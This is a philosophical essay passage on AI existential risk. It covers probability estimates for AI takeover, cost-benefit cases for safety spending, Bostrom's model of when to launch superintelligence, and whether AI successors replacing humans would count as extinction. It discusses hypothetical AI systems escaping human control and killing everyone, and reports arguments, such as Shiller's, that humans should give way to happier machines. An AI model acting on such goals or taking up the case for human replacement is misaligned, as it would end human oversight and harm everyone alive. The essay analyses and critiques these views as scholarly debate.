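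For some years, the usual estimate of the risk was Toby Ord's from 2020, a one in ten chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next century. He estimated a 50% chance that human-level AI would arrive by 2120 and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it did, and multiplied the two.

Some recent estimates are far more urgent. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) quotes him as saying there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he thinks it is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He later put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). He also saw perhaps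 a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slows down. He stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen.

Christiano uses "takeover" to mean a situation in which AI systems pursue goals of their own and people can no longer stop them, which is not the same as extinction. He told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them, but Wells quotes him as calling it "reasonably likely" that many people would die in a takeover, not that everyone would. He also thinks a takeover that killed nobody would be terrible, because it would end human self-determination. Longtermists could count that as an existential catastrophe too. Equivalence views are only about extinction, so they don't settle how bad such an outcome would be for the survivors.

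Even so, the expected number of deaths is large. Suppose the chance of a takeover in the next year is 10% and, purely for illustration, that one takeover in ten would kill everyone. That is a 1% chance of extinction, or 82 million expected deaths, compared with the roughly 62 million people who die each year from all causes.

Torres is much more doubtful about the danger. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, is a widely discussed scenario of how superintelligence could lead to catastrophe. Torres dismisses it as "mostly sci-fi speculation" and argues that adding details to a story makes it more believable but less probable, since all the details have to come true. This is a good reason not to put much weight on any one scenario, but a weaker reason to think catastrophe unlikely, because AI could cause one in many ways. Torres published this in 2025, before AI systems produced the hundreds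 of mathematical results that, as Constantin reports, helped change Christiano's view.

These doubts matter more for an equivalence theorist than for a longtermist. If a programme could cut extinction risk by only one in a million, it would save 8,200 expected lives on an equivalence view, or 500 million if we count Sagan's future people. A longtermist who agreed with Torres about the probabilities could still make AI safety a top priority, but an equivalence theorist would probably prioritise other causes.

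### What governments should spend

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should do far more to prevent catastrophes even if future generations don't matter. They consider a ten-year US programme to guard against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

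American agencies already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death, based on what people will pay for them. Shulman and Thornley use a low official figure of $7 million for each life saved. They calculate that the programme would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation, worth $1.27 trillion. To be cautious, they assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and that the benefit comes only after ten years. With a discount rate of 7% a year, the benefit is worth $646 billion today, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans already alive.

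The weakest part of their case is the cut of 0.1 percentage points, a judgment they illustrate but don't derive. Most of the money goes to biological threats, with at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance. But on their assumptions, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it cut the risk of a global catastrophe by about one in 52,000, counting only the benefits to Americans now alive. Their estimates of AI risk date from 2020 to 2022, and if the danger is now much greater, a reduction of that size should be easier to achieve.

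But a good use of American taxes isn't necessarily the best way to save lives. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2021 that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. At that price, $10 billion would save two million people, if charities had enough good opportunities to spend it on. To match this on an equivalence view, $10 billion of AI safety work would have to reduce extinction risk by about 0.024 percentage points. If the risk is 10%, the work would have to remove about one four-hundredth of it, which doesn't seem out of reach. If the risk is only 0.01%, the work can't match bed nets, because even eliminating the risk entirely would be too small a reduction.

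The case for some projects depends on a further-loss view. Shulman and Thornley's main example is a refuge where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilisation. It would save few people now alive but could save humanity's whole future. They suggest that governments should spend on refuges only as much as citizens are willing to pay. An average of $5 from each American would raise $1.65 billion a year.

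They also think longtermists should not ask governments for more than this. Taken alone, the argument from future lives would justify extreme sacrifices, including cuts to pensions and medical care, for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would never accept such sacrifices. Shulman and Thornley expect the cheaper policy to reduce existential risk by almost as much, because the most effective measures also save present lives cheaply and each further measure reduces risk by less. If they are right, the two views differ less over what governments should do now than the figures for projects A and B suggest.

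### Could the risk be worth taking?

Concern for people now alive can also be a reason to build superintelligence sooner. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what we wanted might cure most of what kills them.

In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it now raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

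We could also wait while researchers make the technology safer. Suppose they reduce the remaining risk by a tenth each year. Bostrom's formula then implies that we should launch once the risk falls to about 19%. At that point another year of research would save about 2% of people from the catastrophe, but about 2% would die of ordinary causes in the meantime. If the risk starts at 50%, the wait is a little over nine years. If it starts at 10%, there is no reason to wait.

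An equivalence view alone doesn't lead to this conclusion, because it covers what would be bad about extinction but not which benefits could justify risking it. Bostrom's simple model also assumes that the value of a life grows in proportion to its length, so a chance of 1,400 years can make up for a high risk of losing 40. Epicureans, who think death harms nobody, would reject this, and so would someone who thinks a person who reaches seventy has had a full life. Bostrom argues against the idea of a full life. He also tests versions of the model in which people care less about distant years or dislike gambling with their lives, and these often favour longer waits.

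The model also adds gains and losses across people. Bostrom acknowledges that the old and the sick have more reason to hurry than the young and healthy. A contractualist could object on behalf of a healthy twenty-year-old who never agreed to the gamble. Because the simple model counts only years of life, it leaves out the terror and pain of a violent death. It also relies on factual assumptions, above all that superintelligence would deliver this medicine and that most people would receive it.

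Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. It leaves out the interests of possible future generations, which would change the answer completely. At the current rate, about 620 million people would die during a ten-year delay. Even if superintelligence would have saved them all, the delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by about one in 800,000, assuming extinction would be a loss as large as Sagan estimated. In Bostrom's simple model, by contrast, a ten-year delay that eliminated the risk would benefit people now alive only if the risk had been above about 21%.

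## If AI replaced us, would humanity be extinct?

Equivalence and further-loss theorists both need to know whose disappearance counts as human extinction to tell when Going Extinct ends and Being Extinct begins. If an asteroid kills everyone, the definition of "humanity" hardly matters, because no humans are left on any definition. But a superintelligence could kill everyone and survive, and on some definitions it would count as human.

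### Narrow and broad definitions

Humanity can be defined narrowly, as the species *Homo sapiens*, or broadly, to include its successors as well. Bostrom defines humanity broadly, as "Earth-originating intelligent life". Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" for *Homo sapiens* and for any descendants with at least comparable moral status, "even if they are non-biological". A being has moral status, roughly, if its interests count for its own sake.

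The same machine can count as part of humanity under one of these two broad definitions but not the other. An ASI that is intelligent but feels nothing seems to meet Bostrom's definition, since it came from Earth. It would probably not meet Greaves and MacAskill's, and it is also unclear whether a company's product is anyone's "descendant".

Torres adds a minimal definition of extinction, on which humanity has gone extinct if instances of humanity existed at one time and none exist at some later time. Suppose there are 8.2 billion people and one ASI on Monday, and the ASI kills all the people on Tuesday. On the narrow definition of humanity, the number of humans falls from 8.2 billion to zero, so humanity is extinct. If the ASI counts as human, one human remains and humanity has survived. Torres remarks that the killing would then be more like genocide than omnicide, the murder of everyone.

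In Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, Torres offers terms that avoid the argument over who is human. Terminal extinction happens if our species disappears entirely and forever, and final extinction happens if it also leaves no successors. If the ASI in this example counts as a successor, it causes terminal but not final extinction.

The same problem arises in AI safety research. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, focuses on human survival partly because people should find it easier to agree on what survival is than on what benefits humanity. But it leaves open whether humanity would be extinct if only emulations (working computer copies of human minds) remained.

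### A machine with a good life

Suppose an ASI kills everyone violently, then lives happily for millions of years and creates other happy machines. An equivalence theorist will think this is as bad as any other violent end, because the suffering and deaths are the same whatever exists afterwards. A utilitarian like Narveson might also have to count any benefit to the ASI, since it already exists, but he would give no weight to the happiness of the machines it later creates.

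A further-loss theorist who accepts the Total View must count all the value of the machines' future. Call this value V, with D (the badness of the deaths) and F (the value of the human future) as before. The takeover is worse than a world where humans survive and never build an ASI only if D + F is greater than V. On Sagan's estimate of 500 trillion future people, 8.2 billion deaths amount to about 0.0016% of F, so a machine future that was 0.002% better than ours would outweigh the killing of everyone alive.

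A believer in the Total View need not want the killing, since it would be better still if humans and machines could both flourish. The conflict arises when they compete for resources. In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres (2025) quotes the philosopher Derek Shiller, who argues that once artificial creatures would live better lives than we do, we should choose to have artificial children and "engineer our extinction" to free resources for them.

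A further-loss theorist who values our species will think something has been lost however happy the machines are. One possible reason, which Finneron-Burns takes from Bernard Williams in *'Humanity'*, is that we feel a kinship with our own kind, so it matters to us that humans make art and discoveries, even if it doesn't matter from the point of view of the cosmos who makes them. Handfield, in *A good exit*, similarly argues that the main reasons to prolong the species are partial and come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He expects that impartial reasons will eventually favour hastening our end.

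Some people who say they value humanity really value what humans can do. Frick's list of what makes humanity special includes complex language, rational thought and the ability to appreciate art, all of which a machine might have. Ord says that if we create new kinds of moral agents, his term "humanity" should include them. Finneron-Burns points out that anyone who disagrees needs to explain why human bodies matter.

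Now suppose nobody dies early. People freely choose to have artificial children instead of biological ones, and the last humans die contentedly in old age. The machines look after them, which solves the problem of a last generation with nobody younger to care for it.

| | The ASI kills everyone | People choose gradual replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence view | Very bad, because of the suffering and deaths | Not bad |
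| Further-loss view based on the Total View | Bad, unless the machines' future is better than ours by enough to outweigh the deaths | Good if the machines' future contains more wellbeing than ours would have |
| Further-loss view that values our species | Very bad, because of the deaths and the loss of the species | Still bad, because of the loss of the species |

Gradual replacement is harder to judge if people upload their minds to computers instead of having artificial children. Torres doubts that an upload would be the same person, and cites the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who calls uploading a technologically sophisticated form of suicide. Torres argues that a computer can run two copies of one mind, and that they can't both be you. That is a good objection to saying that both copies are you, but it doesn't settle whether a single copy would be you.

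If Pigliucci is right, people who upload because they expect to survive have not agreed to die, and an equivalence theorist should regard mass uploading as billions of early deaths. If he is wrong, everyone lives on in another form. *AI Successors Worth Creating?* calls this second outcome a "benign" extinction, in which humanity disappears but its members survive.

### What depends on the definition

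Calling the machines human changes none of the verdicts in the table. An equivalence theorist still counts the same deaths, and on the Total View, wellbeing counts whoever has it. For someone who values *Homo sapiens*, the species is still gone. But the definition does affect what people mean when they say they want to prevent human extinction. Two people could sign the same statement about it even though one wants to preserve our species and the other wants to build its replacement.

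Machines that outlive us would cause trouble for the main argument for equivalence views, which says that once humanity is extinct, there is no one for that state to be bad for. On the narrow definition, this is false if a conscious ASI survives us. The ASI might be miserable, and a person-affecting theorist would have to count its misery. An equivalence theorist can reply that the ASI's life is bad, not our absence, but the argument then needs a more careful second premise, that no one is left for whom *humanity's absence* is bad. That premise might also be false if the ASI missed us.

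Finneron-Burns thinks the right definition of humanity depends on what we value about humans. She considers a virus that destroys everyone's ability to reason, and a world in which every life is wretched. She thinks humanity has ended in both cases, although there are still people. She therefore defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, and concludes that AI replacement would end it even if the machines could do everything we can. Mogensen asks why it matters that others survive us, and we would need an answer before we could say whether machines can take the place of those others.

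Her definition explains why survival in such conditions would be little comfort. But on her definition, humanity could be extinct while billions of people were still suffering, so equivalence theorists can't use it in their argument. She also says that intelligent life continuing without humans is no better than humans going extinct. Her definition implies that humanity ends in both cases, but that alone doesn't support her claim. Someone who thinks a world of happy machines is no better than an empty one still has to explain why the machines' happiness doesn't count.

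### Torres's charge of hidden pro-extinctionism

Torres argues that many people who warn about human extinction favour it on the narrow definition. Torres's main targets are longtermists and transhumanists, who want to use technology to change humans radically. According to *Digital Eugenics*, they rely on "two linguistic tricks". They define humanity so that it includes our successors, and when they say extinction would be terrible, they mean only final extinction.

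Torres uses "digital eugenics" to mean the aim of replacing biological humans with digital beings, either uploaded minds or separate AIs. One of their examples is Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher who held a symposium in San Francisco in June 2025 on creating a "worthy successor" to humanity. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) agrees that such ideas have gradually gained momentum, but adds that some of their supporters explicitly oppose human torment and destruction. Torres acknowledges that people who accept a broad definition of humanity could still call the killing of eight billion people a horrible catastrophe.

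In October 2025 Torres made the charge against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence would kill us all. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* cites the claim, in a 2024 report from Yudkowsky and Soares's own institute, that never building smarter-than-human systems "would be tragic". Torres also quotes Yudkowsky as telling Faggella that he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to get superintelligences that care about each other and have fun, though Yudkowsky added that we don't face this trade-off.

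This shows that Yudkowsky doesn't put the survival of *Homo sapiens* above everything else. But he was comparing a future with only superintelligences to one that never has them, so his answer doesn't imply that he would prefer humans to disappear if humans and superintelligences could coexist.

Torres tends to conflate indifference to our extinction with support for it. They write that many transhumanists and longtermists would be "largely indifferent" to the fate of *Homo sapiens* once posthumans arrived. Indifference is closer to an equivalence view than to pro-extinctionism. Shiller's argument fits the pro-extinctionist label much better. Torres extends the label to the others by predicting that our species would probably not survive in a world run by posthumans. That may well be true, but people who expect to live alongside posthumans could be mistaken about the future without wanting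 our extinction.

Another of Yudkowsky's remarks supports the charge better. He questions whether it would be ethical to have ordinary human children once people could have transhuman ones, though he sees a case for letting existing people refuse brain upgrades. If everyone stopped having ordinary children for this reason, *Homo sapiens* would eventually die out without anyone killing them. Yudkowsky presents this as a question rather than a policy, but the outcome would resemble the gradual replacement in the table.

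An equivalence theorist has no objection to AI replacing humanity if people freely choose it. Torres, who leans towards an equivalence view, objects strongly and writes that we should value our species "as an end in itself", which is a further-loss claim. Torres can oppose forced replacement on an equivalence view, but to oppose voluntary replacement they need something like the "humanism" they also sympathise with.

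Torres might reply that people won't really choose replacement by AI. In a July 2026 article in The Nation on the "merge" with AI, Torres describes how people are growing used to a push to digitise everything, including humanity. If we drift into replacement without deciding on it, an equivalence theorist could object to the lack of consent, at least on the broader version of the view, which counts harms other than suffering and early death.

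Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru group transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism under the acronym TESCREAL. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan grants that the label brings out assumptions these movements share. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who believes one of these ideas as believing them all, when an effective altruist can worry about AI without being a transhumanist.

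### Successors as a last resort

Torres also applies the phrase "digital eugenics" to Lavazza and Vilaça's *Human Extinction and AI* (2024), which starts from the claim that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and should be preserved. Lavazza and Vilaça consider artificial successors only if extinction is already impending, for example because of irreversible climate change or an incurable virus. Humanoid robots that had learned to imitate us might then save part of what would otherwise be lost. On this proposal, successors make Being Extinct less bad, but still worse than survival.

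The critic who replied to Torres's superintelligence article rejects the label "digital eugenics" for Lavazza and Vilaça's proposal. Torres describes digital eugenicists as people who "want to do away with biology altogether", and Lavazza and Vilaça do not want that, so the critic is right by Torres's own definition. The word "eugenics" fits slightly better with another part of their paper, where they ask which people and traits the robots should copy, whether to exclude criminals, and whether an algorithm should decide. Even so, choosing the traits of a last-resort successor is very different from wanting to be replaced.

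Lavazza and Vilaça also suggest that an ASI that killed us might itself be a "super-successor", because humans would have created and educated it. *AI Successors Worth Creating?* finds this unlikely because, in the usual scenarios, the ASI is a tool without consciousness that pursues a goal in some perverse way, such as giving everyone cancer to speed up the search for a cure. Robots kept in reserve would not be much protection against such a system either. If they could stop it from interfering with them, they should also be able to stop it from killing us.

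Lavazza and Vilaça think that even successors without consciousness would preserve some value, since they could behave morally and perhaps restart life from chemicals, leading eventually to beings like us. On Torres's minimal definition, humanity could then go extinct and come back. *AI Successors Worth Creating?* is more doubtful. It asks how many of us would want extra years of life as a kind of sleepwalker, unaware of everything we did, even if we became extraordinary pianists. If wellbeing requires experience, V is zero for a world of such machines, so on the Total View their existence adds no value. Someone who cares about finishing science might still see some point in them.

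It would be hard to know whether our successors were conscious. Lavazza and Vilaça describe a test for machine consciousness that checks, for instance, whether a machine conceives of itself as something other than its physical self. They think advanced language models could easily pass it unless their training prevented them, and that a machine that passed might still feel nothing. People who agreed to be replaced because machines had passed such a test could be wrong about whether anyone would be left to have a future.
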